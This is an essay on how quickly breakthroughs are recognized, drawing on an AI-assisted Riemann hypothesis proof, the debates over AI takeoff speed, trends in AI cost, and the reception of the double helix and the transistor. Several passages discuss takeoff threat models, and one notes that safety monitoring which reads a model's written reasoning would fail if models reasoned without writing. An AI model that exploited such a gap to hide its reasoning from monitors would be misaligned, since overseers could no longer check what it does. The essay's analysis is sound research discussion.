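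By 23:51 UTC on the day of the release, two independent checking programs had accepted the complete proof, according to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The following afternoon the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out the four things they had established:

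1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it there.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people had tried it on their own machines.
3. The code proves that statement and not a subtly different one. Two separate tools compared the two.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

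*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) notes that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published these four questions eight days before the release. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* had already described the formal statement in 2025. Mathematicians had in effect agreed beforehand on what would count as success. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes separate checks that Rubinstein ran at the University of Waterloo, which also finished on November 21 without errors.

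The question's fame alone cannot explain this speed. In 2012 the Japanese mathematician Shinichi Mochizuki announced a proof of the abc conjecture, another famous problem about whole numbers. Six years later, Cook (2018) described the proof as 500 dense pages that nobody understood and reported that two highly respected mathematicians had judged it flawed beyond repair. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a rival proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Readers reported problems within hours, and nobody could certify it overnight. Even in less troubled cases, a significant proof usually takes months to check, as Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

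A computer check also isn't enough for immediate recognition unless the question is famous. OpenAI released 377 mathematical results on October 6. Thirteen days later, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) singled out one, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which a Stanford mathematician called the most significant AI achievement in mathematics so far. A computer can confirm that hundreds of theorems are true, but people who know the field have to judge which ones matter. In this case they could do so quickly because number theorists had spent more than a century working out what would follow if the result were true.

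Specialists recognized Alpöge's proof without understanding it. One expert told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that Alpöge's outline "reads like it was written by an insane person", and that the Lean version was the only reason to take it seriously. Rubinstein's 265-page guide still left thirteen of the necessary steps unproved in ordinary mathematical terms. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that the institute will not pay the prize until mathematicians understand and broadly accept the argument.

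### Answers and tools

The mathematicians who accepted the proof in a day still cannot say how useful its ideas will be, and finding out may take years. Tao explained in March that mathematicians value such problems partly because solving them should require new mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Williams writes that the proof is too long and too rough for anyone to know yet whether it contains either.

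Whether specialists see a breakthrough at once depends on whether it is an answer or a tool. An answer settles a question that a field has already posed. Researchers already know what it would be worth, so they only have to check that it is right. A tool is a method, an instrument or an idea whose value depends on what people later do with it, so checking that it works does not reveal that value. The mathematician Stephen Smale makes a similar point in *Obstructions to new ideas*. He says that Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem was welcomed immediately because it fit the existing framework, whereas the work of Copernicus, Kepler and Galileo challenged the framework and took far longer to win acceptance. Wiles's readers also found a serious gap in the proof within months of his 1993 announcement, and he repaired it the following year.

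Superconductivity fits the distinction well. Physicists already ranked superconductors by critical temperature, and 35 kelvin was plainly better than 23. X-rays fit badly, because they were a new tool and were still recognized quickly. No physicist had asked for a ray that passes through flesh, but surgeons had always wanted to find bullets and broken bones without cutting, and they could see from one photograph of a hand that X-rays made this possible. Tools can win quick recognition if they meet a need that people already feel. Neither Mendel's ratios nor Avery's experiment met such a need for most biologists of the time.

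### Which kind a capability-defining insight would be

There are good reasons to expect AI researchers to recognize a capability-defining insight at once. They constantly measure their models by scores on standard tests and by the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts data it has not seen. A better idea improves these results, as happened when the neural network AlexNet won an image-recognition contest in 2012. Rivals who know the idea can train their own model and compare. They also have a lot of money at stake, so they are unlikely to ignore a large improvement.

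Alpöge's work is evidence that experts can also see quickly what a new method is useful for. According to Mowshowitz, Alpöge's own timeline begins on October 6, when OpenAI announced a technique, and ends on November 16 with the finished result. He had used the technique on the hardest problem in the field in about six weeks. He was an exceptional specialist with an exceptional AI system, so this is closer to the fastest possible case than to a typical one.

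The main argument against this view is that some ideas bring large gains only when developers train much larger models on far more data. In a small experiment, such an idea may lower the loss no more than dozens of other tricks that never become important. Researchers would then see that it works but not that it matters, because they don't yet have the larger model that could show this. They also test only for abilities that someone has thought of, so a new ability could go unnoticed in an existing model, as the image of the coins did in Goodspeed's files.

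Alignment researchers also need to know how a new idea affects their safety methods, and no standard score measures that. The reaction to the Riemann proof shows how hard this is to judge. Yudkowsky and Williams agreed that the proof was correct and historic, but that did not settle what it meant for AI. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky calling the problem the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", a warning sign that people had named decades in advance. Yudkowsky argued that the methods behind the proof should extend to any task with a definite test, including improving AI itself. Williams thought that possible but also took seriously the opposite, that a system might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

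A capability-defining insight could easily answer one group's question and serve as another group's tool. The engineers who try it may see the loss fall within days, but they will learn what a much larger model built on it can do only after training one.

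## The view that no single insight is decisive

On the third view, progress comes from many small steps and from the growing amounts of money, labor and equipment behind them, so there is seldom a single event to recognize or miss. The two views above both treat a breakthrough as such an event. If the third view is right, contemporaries who judged no single paper decisive may have been correct.

### Merton on multiple discovery

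In 1961 the American sociologist Robert Merton argued that most discoveries would have happened without the people who made them. His evidence was "multiples", discoveries that two or more scientists made independently, such as calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). He and his colleague Elinor Barber studied 264 of them. He thought that even a discovery with one known discoverer was a potential multiple, because scientists who learn that a rival has published usually drop the work and leave no trace of it. He also denied that great scientists were exceptions. By his and Barber's count, Lord Kelvin took part in at least 32 multiples.

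The historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed in 1963 that Merton's counts are close to what chance would produce. He imagined 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded men who each reach for one at random. The share of apples that exactly *k* men reach for is about e⁻¹/*k*!, a Poisson distribution with an average of one man per apple.

| Independent discoverers | Merton's multiples | Price's model, per 1,000 possible discoveries |
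|---|---|---|
| None | – | 368 |
| One | – | 368 |
| Two | 179 | 184 |
| Three | 51 | 61 |
| Four | 17 | 15 |
| Five | 6 | 3 |
| Six or more | 11 | 1 |

Merton's cases were not a random sample, so the model's close fit to them doesn't prove it right. But if it is roughly right, discoveries with a single discoverer outnumber multiples, and as many possible discoveries go unmade as have a single discoverer. In the model, chance can delay a discovery that many people could have made.

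Merton's evidence is also more about whether a field needed a particular discoverer than about whether it needed the discovery. If Darwin had drowned on the *Beagle*, biologists would have learned of natural selection from Wallace, and their field would have depended on it just as much. A multiple shows only that a field would probably have got the idea eventually. The wait could still be long. About a third of Merton's multiples involved a gap of ten years or more, and Mendel's paper was rediscovered 34 years after it was published.

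### Hanson on the size of innovations

The economist Robin Hanson made a related argument about AI in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, who thought that a small team might find a few deep insights and build an AI that quickly outgrew the rest of the world. Hanson replied that innovations that large are very rare. He argued that economies grow through many small improvements, which firms copy and buy from one another, so no team gets far ahead by itself. He later cited research showing that citations are spread unevenly across scientific papers in much the same way in every field, after adjusting for the field's average. He saw no reason to expect AI research to be an exception.

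Citations measure an idea's importance only loosely. In every field, a few papers also receive far more citations than the rest, so a field could owe most of its progress to small steps and still depend on one of those few papers.

Hanson also expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of human brains running on computers, which looks less likely now that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes Paul Christiano as having taken over the gradualist side of the argument from Hanson. Christiano is an alignment researcher who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback.

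### Christiano's case for continuous progress

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, asked whether AGI would arrive as a breakthrough within a small group or as a continuous acceleration across the economy. He expected the second, and made the testable prediction that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

His main argument is that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the technology itself, so someone will build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would still transform the world, so the transformation will be under way before the extremely powerful AI exists. Investors also have reason to fund the weaker system. If a project that could take over the world is worth a given sum, half that sum would have been well spent six months earlier on a system that could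 only earn enormous profits.

Human evolution is the obvious counterexample, because a fairly small genetic change separates chimpanzees from humans, who can build nuclear reactors. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build reactors, whereas developers are trying to make AI useful. Measures tend to rise steadily when many people are working to improve them, but can jump suddenly when nobody is.

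Yudkowsky responded to the essay point by point in September 2021 and then debated it with Christiano. He accepted that every powerful system has slightly weaker precursors but denied that they have slightly weaker effects. One of his examples was a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones but grows without limit if each leads to 1.001. He also argued that nobody had launched a currency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and got a tenth of its transactions. He thought AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, broke the trend in computer Go despite containing little new technology. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump, and that rapid progress had been possible because so few people had worked on Go before.

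Their disagreement therefore depends on whether AI research is more like a competitive industry, where thousands of people push up the same measure, or a reactor approaching a threshold. The history of technology includes both kinds of case, so it matters how common each has been.

### How often technologies have jumped

The largest collection of relevant cases comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group extended until 2020. It measured a jump by how many years early the progress came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new machine reaches 800. Those 200 units would normally have taken 100 years but took five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump substantial if the progress came at least ten years early, large if it came at least a hundred years early, and robust if the researchers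 judged it clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend.

They examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Twenty trends contained at least one substantial jump. In total there were 88 such jumps, which came from 63 events, but only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, discusses the ten one by one and suggests causes for most of them. Six show how varied the causes were:

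| Event | What jumped | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|
| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | One engineer's ambition; the ship lost money for years |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | Germany wanted to frighten Parisians, which justified an otherwise impractical gun |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the ocean | Aircraft were already much faster than ships and finally had the range |
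| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | New physics, a critical mass, and about $23 billion in 2018 money |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | An unpowered missile can get that far only if it travels extremely fast |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Superconducting temperature | A new class of materials |

The others were an Egyptian pyramid, two transatlantic telegraph cables and the George Washington Bridge. Only the nuclear weapons and the superconductor clearly followed from a recent change in basic science. For the airplane and the missile, steady progress on one measure passed a threshold that caused a sudden jump on another. Grace notes that anyone comparing the speeds of rockets and airplanes could have predicted the missile jump.

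Many famous inventions caused no clear jump in progress. AI Impacts found that AlexNet did not produce a jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, though it had only two earlier years of contest results for comparison. Chess programs improved smoothly from 1984 to 2018. Penicillin did not cause a sudden drop in American syphilis deaths, and the evidence on Eli Whitney's cotton gin was too poor to tell.

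These figures probably overstate how often jumps happen, because AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain one, and found large, robust jumps in 32% of them. *A prior for technological discontinuities* examined 50 technologies chosen roughly at random and found probable big jumps in 12. Its author guessed that a stricter check would leave about four, or 8%, and thought even that might be too high. Large jumps are therefore uncommon but not extremely rare.

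The study's results fit Christiano's point about deliberate effort. Measures of a product's particular features, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 substantial jumps each, while all other measures averaged 0.7. Ship owners want cheap transport more than size, so one eccentric could break the size record by a wide margin.

### What current measurements show

AI developers compete hard on their models' capabilities and cost, and the cost has been falling quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarize estimates by the research group Epoch AI. The group estimated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks (standard tests) in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. On a test of PhD-level science questions, the cost of scoring 75% fell from about 30 cents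 a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

Costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. They fell fastest, by 66% a quarter, just after a model first reached a given score, and about half as fast two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up.

Other methods give much slower declines. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a quality-adjusted price index from 3,208 models. The index fell by about half in a year, but by only about 10% when measured the way statistical agencies measure software prices. The price of a completed task stopped falling because newer models write out long chains of reasoning and so process far more text per task. The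 estimates differ mainly because Epoch AI tracked the cheapest model that reaches a given score, whereas Zhu's index covers the whole market.

Hardware explains only a small part of Epoch AI's 13-fold annual fall. According to Epoch AI, buyers of AI chips got about 49% more performance per dollar each year from 2023 to 2025. Dividing 13 by 1.49 leaves a factor of nearly nine a year for better algorithms, smaller models that do the work of larger ones, and price competition.

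Computing power matters more for what the best models can do than for the cost of a fixed ability. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models grows fivefold a year. Anson Ho and colleagues at the same group estimated in 2024 that better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, roughly a threefold gain each year. They estimated that growth in computing power contributed more than better algorithms did. These estimates favor the third view, since a field that improves this fast through spending alone needs fewer great ideas.

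### How a large insight can hide in a smooth trend

A smooth trend does not show that each step was small. AI Impacts measured jumps in years of normal progress, so the same improvement counts as a smaller jump in a faster-moving field. An idea that cut the cost of AI tenfold overnight would equal less than eleven months of progress at the rate Epoch AI reported. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer was equivalent to a 3- to 46-fold increase in computing power. At a threefold gain each year, that is between one and three and a half years of normal progress in algorithms, well below AI Impacts' ten-year minimum.

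A trend also doesn't show what would have happened without a particular insight. Suppose the cost of some task falls tenfold every year for five years. In the first two years, all the gains come from refining an old design, which then can't be improved any further. The remaining gains come from a new design that was invented in the first year and was no better at first. Without the new design, the cost would have stayed at a hundredth of its original level, a thousand times higher than it is now. The new design was therefore decisive, but on a logarithmic scale the cost still falls in a straight line, with nothing to mark the new design's contribution.

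Something like this may happen regularly if researchers look for new ideas mainly when old ones stop working. One reader of Astral Codex Ten described the AI companies as content to scale up their current methods and ready to search together for a new approach if scaling stops working. Progress would then depart from the trend only briefly, however important the replacement was.

Superconductors are a real example of the same problem. Bednorz and Müller's 1986 material led many researchers to study copper oxides, but it was only a 26-year jump by AI Impacts' measure, and Grace did not count it as robust because the earlier record was uneven. The clear jump, of 140 years, came in 1987 with a related material. Someone watching only the temperature record could easily have missed the 1986 discovery that made the later jump possible.

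### Whether a straight line can always be found

Yudkowsky had a more general objection to smooth graphs. He told Christiano that trends sometimes continue and sometimes break, and that afterwards somebody can always find a graph on which events follow a straight line, so the graph is no evidence that anyone could have predicted them. A reader of Astral Codex Ten similarly argued that AlphaGo's playing strength probably rose smoothly from month to month inside DeepMind, but everyone outside saw a machine suddenly beat a champion.

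The *Great Eastern* supports Yudkowsky's point, because whether the ship was a dramatic jump in size depends on which curve is fitted to the same data. If ship sizes were growing exponentially, it was about 400 years ahead of its time. But a steeper, hyperbolic curve fits the sizes of British warships better, and on that curve the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead.

People looking for jumps have the same freedom, since they can choose a narrow measure or a short period in which one appears. So the objection weakens claims of discontinuity as much as claims of continuity, unless someone fixed the measure and the curve beforehand. AI Impacts partly avoided this problem by comparing each new record only with earlier ones, but its researchers still chose the measures and curves in hindsight.

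Forecasts avoid the problem. Christiano and Yudkowsky published forecasts of whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano gave it an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. The result favors Yudkowsky, but only by a factor of about two, and both men had thought it unlikely. Epoch AI's figure allows a fairer test of the gradualist view, because anyone can check whether the cost of a given score falls roughly 13-fold again by September 2027.

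### Watching trends instead of papers

If this view is right, alignment researchers should track the cost of particular abilities, the computing power used in training and the scores of the best models, and prepare for the levels those trends will reach. They shouldn't spend much effort guessing which new paper is the decisive one. For example, if a model can do some dangerous task for $1,000, Epoch AI's rate implies a cost of about $77 a year later and $6 the year after. That would give researchers a rough date by which many people could afford it. Zhu's finding about completed tasks suggests that the real decline could be much slower, so the date depends heavily on the choice of measure.

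A change in a trend's slope deserves more attention than one surprising result. Grace counted fifteen trends whose growth rate changed sharply, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She had not checked this carefully, but it suggests that a jump often begins a period of faster growth. The missile case is another reason to watch measures that are still unimpressive but rising quickly, and to work out which thresholds they are about to cross.

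Gradual progress can still leave little time to respond. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to skiing down Mount Everest, whose slope is continuous all the way. The post describes a model by researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and far exceeds human ability within another year.

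Outsiders also can't follow a trend that a company doesn't disclose. OpenAI's models began to improve faster on one basic measure in early 2026, but the company did not publish the record until November.

Public trends show how capable systems are, but not how they work. Some safety methods depend on reading the reasoning that models write out in words. A new design that let models reason without writing anything down would stop those methods from working, even if its scores and costs stayed on trend. Alignment researchers would learn of that change by reading about the design, because the trends would not show it.

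## How the double helix and the transistor were received

Journalists now describe the double helix and the transistor as breakthroughs that the press overlooked. In each case, a few rivals had been working on the same problem, and some of their reactions are on record. Those reactions can help show whether specialists see a breakthrough's importance at once and only outsiders are slow, or whether everyone sees it only in hindsight.

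### What Watson and Crick proposed

By 1953 chemists knew that DNA consists of long chains of sugar and phosphate groups, with one of four bases attached to each sugar: adenine (A), thymine (T), guanine (G) or cytosine (C). Nobody knew how the chains fit together in space, or how a gene could copy itself.

James Watson, an American biologist, and Francis Crick, a British physicist turned biologist, worked on the structure of DNA at the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Discovery of the Double Helix, 1951-1953*, they built models and tried to fit them to other people's results, and did no experiments on DNA themselves. Chargaff had found that DNA always contains as much A as T, and as much G as C. At King's College London, Rosalind Franklin and Maurice Wilkins had taken X-ray images that suggested a helix, and Wilkins showed Watson some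 of Franklin's evidence without her knowledge.

On February 28, 1953, Watson was moving cardboard cut-outs of the bases around his desk when he noticed that A paired with T has almost the same shape as G paired with C. Because the pairs are equally wide, they can sit like rungs between two backbones without making them bulge. Watson and Crick therefore proposed two chains that wind around each other and run in opposite directions, with the backbones on the outside and the paired bases on the inside. This explained Chargaff's ratios, since every A on one chain faces a T on the other.

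The pairing also suggested how DNA could copy itself. If a stretch of one chain reads A-T-G-C, the stretch opposite must read T-A-C-G, so each chain holds the information needed to rebuild the other. If the two chains separated and each collected matching bases, the result would be two molecules identical to the original.

Watson and Crick announced the structure on April 25 in a one-page paper in *Nature*. They cautioned that it "must be regarded as unproved" until better data were available (text reprinted by the Exploratorium). They spent one sentence on how DNA might be copied and developed the idea in a second paper on May 30. Despite Avery's work, many scientists still thought genes were made of protein, so a way to copy DNA was not obviously a way to copy genes.

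### What the rivals wrote

Very few people could judge the structure. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Stuff of Genes* estimates that in January 1953 the scientists who knew of DNA at all numbered in the low hundreds, and that perhaps a dozen were interested in its three-dimensional structure. In this case "specialists" means roughly that dozen.

The most formidable of them was Linus Pauling, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), who had proposed his own three-chain model in February. On April 20, five days before *Nature* published the Cambridge paper, Pauling (1953) wrote to his colleague Max Delbrück that he was "very deeply impressed". He thought the structure was very probably right, though there was still a chance it was wrong, and called it "the most significant step forward that has been taken for a long time". He explained that he had made his own mistake because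 his X-ray photographs combined the patterns of two forms of DNA, which the King's College group had discovered but not announced.

Pauling's letter is unusually good evidence of how the double helix was received. He had just lost the race to find the structure, so he had good reason to look for faults in the winning model. He also wrote before anyone had tested the model or built on it, so its later fame could not have influenced him.

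Delbrück, a physicist who had become a leading virus researcher, was already trying to get Watson an invitation to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's June symposium on viruses, as he told him in a letter of April 17 (CSHL Archives, *DNA Letters, 1951-1953*, 2013). The invitation went out ten days later. On May 1 Delbrück explained to Watson that he had sworn, with Pauling's support, that the structure was "of basic importance" to at least half a dozen of the main papers at the meeting.

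Pauling telephoned Harry Weaver of the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, a polio charity that funded virus research, and Weaver agreed to pay for Watson's trip to the United States. Weaver suggested saving money by keeping him in California for the summer. Pauling replied that Watson's work with Crick might well be important enough to justify sending him back to Cambridge, even for two months. Watson presented the double helix at Cold Spring Harbor in June. Specialists had changed a conference program and found the money within weeks, and some of this happened before the paper was in print.

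The discoverers' own first reactions are harder to establish, because both men's recollections date from long after the event. Watson recalled that on February 28 Crick told everyone at lunch in a Cambridge pub that they had "found the secret of life". The National Library of Medicine notes that Crick did not remember this, though he did remember telling his wife that evening that they seemed to have made a big discovery. Years later she told him that she hadn't believed him, because he was always coming home and saying things like that. If she remembered correctly, she had good reason to doubt him.

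### The quiet debut

Outside that small circle the response was much weaker. In *Quiet debut for the double helix*, the historian Robert Olby (2003) counted the papers in *Nature* from 1950 to 1960 that dealt with any aspect of DNA, and those that mentioned the double helix or cited any of the 1953 papers on DNA's structure. The number of DNA papers rose during the decade, partly because the journal was growing, but the number that referred to the double helix did not. He found a similar pattern in *Science*.

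Overbye (2004), in *How the Media First Missed the Story of DNA's Discovery*, reports Olby's count that only seven of the 20 articles on DNA in *Nature* in 1953 mentioned the double helix. This count partly understates how readily the discovery was recognized, because Watson and Crick published on April 25. If the 20 articles came out at an even rate, about six appeared before anyone could have mentioned the structure. But the count may also overstate recognition by other scientists. Olby lists seven papers in *Nature* that year on DNA's structure and function, and six came from Watson and Crick or from King's College. If these are the same seven, almost nobody outside the two groups that had done the work mentioned the double helix in the journal that year.

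Olby found that only one British national newspaper, the *News Chronicle*, referred to the double helix in 1953. It ran the story on its front page on May 15, after the Cavendish's director, Lawrence Bragg, had given a talk in London. The headline was "Why you are you: nearer the secret of life".

American readers may have had one chance to read the news that week. Overbye reports that Watson's biographer, Victor McElheny, found a clipping of a six-paragraph *New York Times* article dated May 16, but that the article is not in the newspaper's databases. Editors probably ran it in an early edition and then dropped it to make room for something else. On June 13 the newspaper described DNA as "a substance as important to biologists as uranium is to nuclear physicists". The reporter, writing from London, did not know that Watson had spoken about the structure a week earlier at Cold Spring Harbor,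 a train ride from New York.

*Science News Letter* made the double helix its top story of 1953, ahead of the polio vaccine and the first ascent of Everest, according to the *90th Anniversary Issue* of *Science News*, as the magazine is now called. It had not reported the discovery before that ranking appeared on December 19. Its editors wrote that the structure was arousing about as much interest in chemistry and biology "as anything that has happened in many months". That was high praise for a year's work, but modest for what became the century's most famous discovery in biology.

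### Why many biochemists ignored it

Olby's most telling evidence concerns biochemists, who did most of the existing research on DNA. In the early 1950s, their main debate was over how cells make proteins. Supporters of the peptide theory believed that enzymes join small fragments step by step, while supporters of the template theory believed that the cell assembles each protein along a template, probably a gene. A structure for DNA mattered a great deal to the template theory but hardly at all to the peptide theory, which had many prominent supporters.

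In *Nature* on June 6, 1953, a week after Watson and Crick's second paper, Peter Campbell and Thomas Work criticized the idea that genes direct the making of proteins. They called the gene "essentially an abstract idea" and warned that it might be a mistake to identify it with any particular substance. Their doubts were reasonable, because Watson and Crick's papers did not explain how a sequence of bases might specify a protein, and nobody else could yet either.

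More surprisingly, Chargaff, whose ratios the structure explained, did not mention the double helix in his scientific papers of the mid-1950s. Neither did Alexander Dounce, who had proposed in 1952 that DNA controls the order of bases in RNA, a related molecule, and that RNA controls the order of the building blocks in proteins. Olby infers that some biochemists had their own agendas and did not at first see the double helix as an aid to their work.

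When Joseph Fruton revised his widely used textbook *General Biochemistry* in January 1957, he gave the double helix one paragraph and called it an "ingenious speculation". His caution had some basis, since Watson and Crick themselves had written in 1954 that the structure "could in no sense be considered proved". Arthur Kornberg, who discovered the enzyme that copies DNA, recalled in 1989 that the significance of the double helix "did not intrude" into his work until 1956. He had come to the question of how DNA is copied by studying how cells make its units.

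Olby also names researchers who took the structure seriously from the start. Matthew Meselson and Alexander Rich built their careers on its implications, and Seymour Benzer and Sydney Brenner redirected their research to follow it up.

### Two ways of counting citations

Gingras (2010), in *Revisiting the "Quiet Debut" of the Double Helix*, disputes the conclusion that the scientific community was slow to respond. He found that scientists cited Watson and Crick's April 1953 paper widely, compared with the average paper of the time, from the year of publication through 1970, the end of the period he studied. The citations came from a wide range of journals. He concludes that the paper had an immediate impact and never fell into "relative oblivion". He also objects to studying a few leading figures and treating their reactions as the whole community's.

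The two historians disagree largely because they measured the reception of Watson and Crick's paper differently. Olby asked what share of DNA papers mentioned the double helix, while Gingras compared the paper's citations with those of other papers, most of which receive very few. Suppose, using invented numbers, that scientists publish 300 papers on DNA in a year, that 30 of them cite Watson and Crick, and that an average paper of the same age receives two citations. Watson and Crick's paper then has fifteen times the average number of citations, but 90% of the DNA papers do not cite it. Gingras's description of the paper as widely cited and Olby's description of the response as muted could both be accurate.

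Olby's share is also a poor measure of disbelief. Much DNA research concerned how to extract DNA, how much of it each cell contains, and how radiation damages it. A chemist who measured the amount of DNA in a cell had no need to cite the double helix, even if convinced by it. Gingras's comparison has a different weakness, since an author who calls a structure an ingenious speculation will also cite it.

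Gingras's evidence is strongest on whether scientists noticed the paper, and it shows that scientists across many fields did so at once. Olby's is strongest on whether they accepted the structure. Fruton's textbook shows that at least one influential biochemist had not accepted it four years later, and Olby's other cases suggest that he was not alone. Whether the paper was "not frequently cited at first", as the National Library of Medicine puts it, depends on how many citations one expects for a paper that later became so famous.

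### The unwinding problem

The double helix also faced a serious scientific objection. Its two chains wind around each other about once every ten base pairs, so a cell must somehow unwind them to copy its DNA. The pieces of bacterial DNA that researchers could then extract were roughly 10,000 base pairs long, so each would have to unwind about a thousand turns before the bacterium divided, which can take less than an hour.

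Watson and Crick admitted in 1953 that unwinding the double helix to copy it was a "formidable" problem. *Closing the DNA replication cycle* quotes them conceding that it was hard to see how the chains could separate "without everything getting tangled", but adding that "we do not feel that this objection will be insuperable". They had no mechanism to offer, so this was a prediction. Delbrück, who had vouched for the structure's importance, was less sure of the copying scheme. In 1954 he proposed a different one in which the chains break and rejoin during copying, so they never need to unwind over their whole length.

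Meselson and his Caltech colleague Franklin Stahl found a way to test such schemes. *The Replication of DNA in Escherichia coli* (Meselson and Stahl, 1958) describes how they grew bacteria for 14 generations on food whose only nitrogen was a heavy form, which the bacteria built into their DNA. They then suddenly switched the bacteria to ordinary nitrogen, so that any new DNA would be lighter, and took samples over the next few generations.

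To measure the density of the DNA, they mixed each sample with a solution of cesium chloride, a heavy salt, and spun it for 20 hours at 140,000 times the force of gravity. Spinning makes the solution denser toward the bottom of the tube. The DNA sinks or rises to the level that matches its own density, where it forms a narrow band that shows up in ultraviolet photographs. Heavy DNA settles below ordinary DNA, and half-heavy DNA settles midway between them.

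Each proposed way of copying predicts a different pattern:

| Time after the switch | If the old molecule stays whole | If old material scatters evenly through all the copies | If each old chain takes a new partner (Watson and Crick) | What Meselson and Stahl saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One generation | Equal amounts of heavy and light | All half-heavy | All half-heavy | All half-heavy |
| Two generations | One quarter heavy, three quarters light | All quarter-heavy | Equal amounts of half-heavy and light | Equal amounts of half-heavy and light |

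Only Watson and Crick's scheme matches both rows. Meselson and Stahl then heated the half-heavy DNA to 100°C for half an hour. It separated into equal amounts of heavy and light DNA, each with about half the original molecular weight. The two halves of the parent molecule were therefore continuous, which ruled out the scheme of Delbrück, who submitted the paper to the journal.

Meselson and Stahl answered the unwinding objection by showing that the two halves of DNA separate inside living cells, so cells must have some way to untangle them. They listed the mechanism of separation among the questions still open. They also pointed out that heated salmon DNA, unlike bacterial DNA, kept its full molecular weight, and that they had not shown that each half was a single chain. Biologists later discovered topoisomerases, enzymes that untangle DNA by cutting and rejoining it.

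Evidence that DNA directs the making of proteins followed quickly. In 1957 Crick proposed that the order of bases specifies the order of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei used an artificial RNA with only one kind of base and obtained a protein-like chain with only one kind of amino acid, which gave them the first entry in the genetic code. Watson, Crick and Wilkins received the Nobel Prize in medicine in 1962, four years after Franklin died.

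These later results were complements, needed before the structure's full importance could be seen. Olby thinks the biochemists became seriously interested only once a mechanism for making proteins began to take shape. If so, most were waiting for evidence on the question they cared about. Their delay was four to eight years, compared with a few weeks for Pauling and Delbrück.

### What the transistor did

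Bell Telephone Laboratories, part of the American telephone company AT&T, wanted something like the transistor more than a decade before it had one. In the 1940s telephones, radios and the first electronic computers all used vacuum tubes to amplify weak electrical signals. These glass bulbs were bulky, hot and fragile, and needed time to warm up. AT&T also used millions of relays, mechanical switches that connected calls. According to IEEE-USA, an engineers' organization, the search for a replacement began in 1936, when Mervin Kelly, Bell's research director, started a group to look for solid materials that could both amplify signals and connect calls.

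William Shockley, the first scientist Kelly hired for the work, designed an amplifier in which an electric field would control the current through a thin slab of semiconductor, a material such as germanium or silicon that conducts electricity better than glass but worse than copper. Bray (1997), in *A Case Study in Serendipity*, writes that the effect was about 1,500 times weaker than Shockley had calculated. In 1946 his colleague John Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped at the surface were shielding the interior from the field.

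Bardeen and the experimenter Walter Brattain spent the following year trying to get around these trapped electrons. The decisive step was partly an accident. Brattain caused a spark that he thought had ruined his apparatus. He carried on anyway, with a metal point slightly outside its intended position, and saw an effect opposite in sign to the one he was looking for. Bardeen realized that the nearby contact was feeding charge directly into the germanium. On December 16, 1947, they had a working amplifier based on this principle.

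*New Amplifier*, a news item from the American Institute of Physics, explained the transistor to physicists in the summer of 1948. Two fine wires rest on a small block of germanium, about two thousandths of an inch apart, with a third connection on the far side. Most electrons in the germanium are fixed in place and bind the atoms together. If one leaves, it creates a hole, which acts as a positive charge and can move through the solid like a bubble through a liquid. The first wire feeds holes into a thin layer at the surface, and the second collects them. Small changes in the signal at the first wire produce much larger ones at the second, with a power gain of about 100. The device works as soon as it is switched on because nothing has to heat up.

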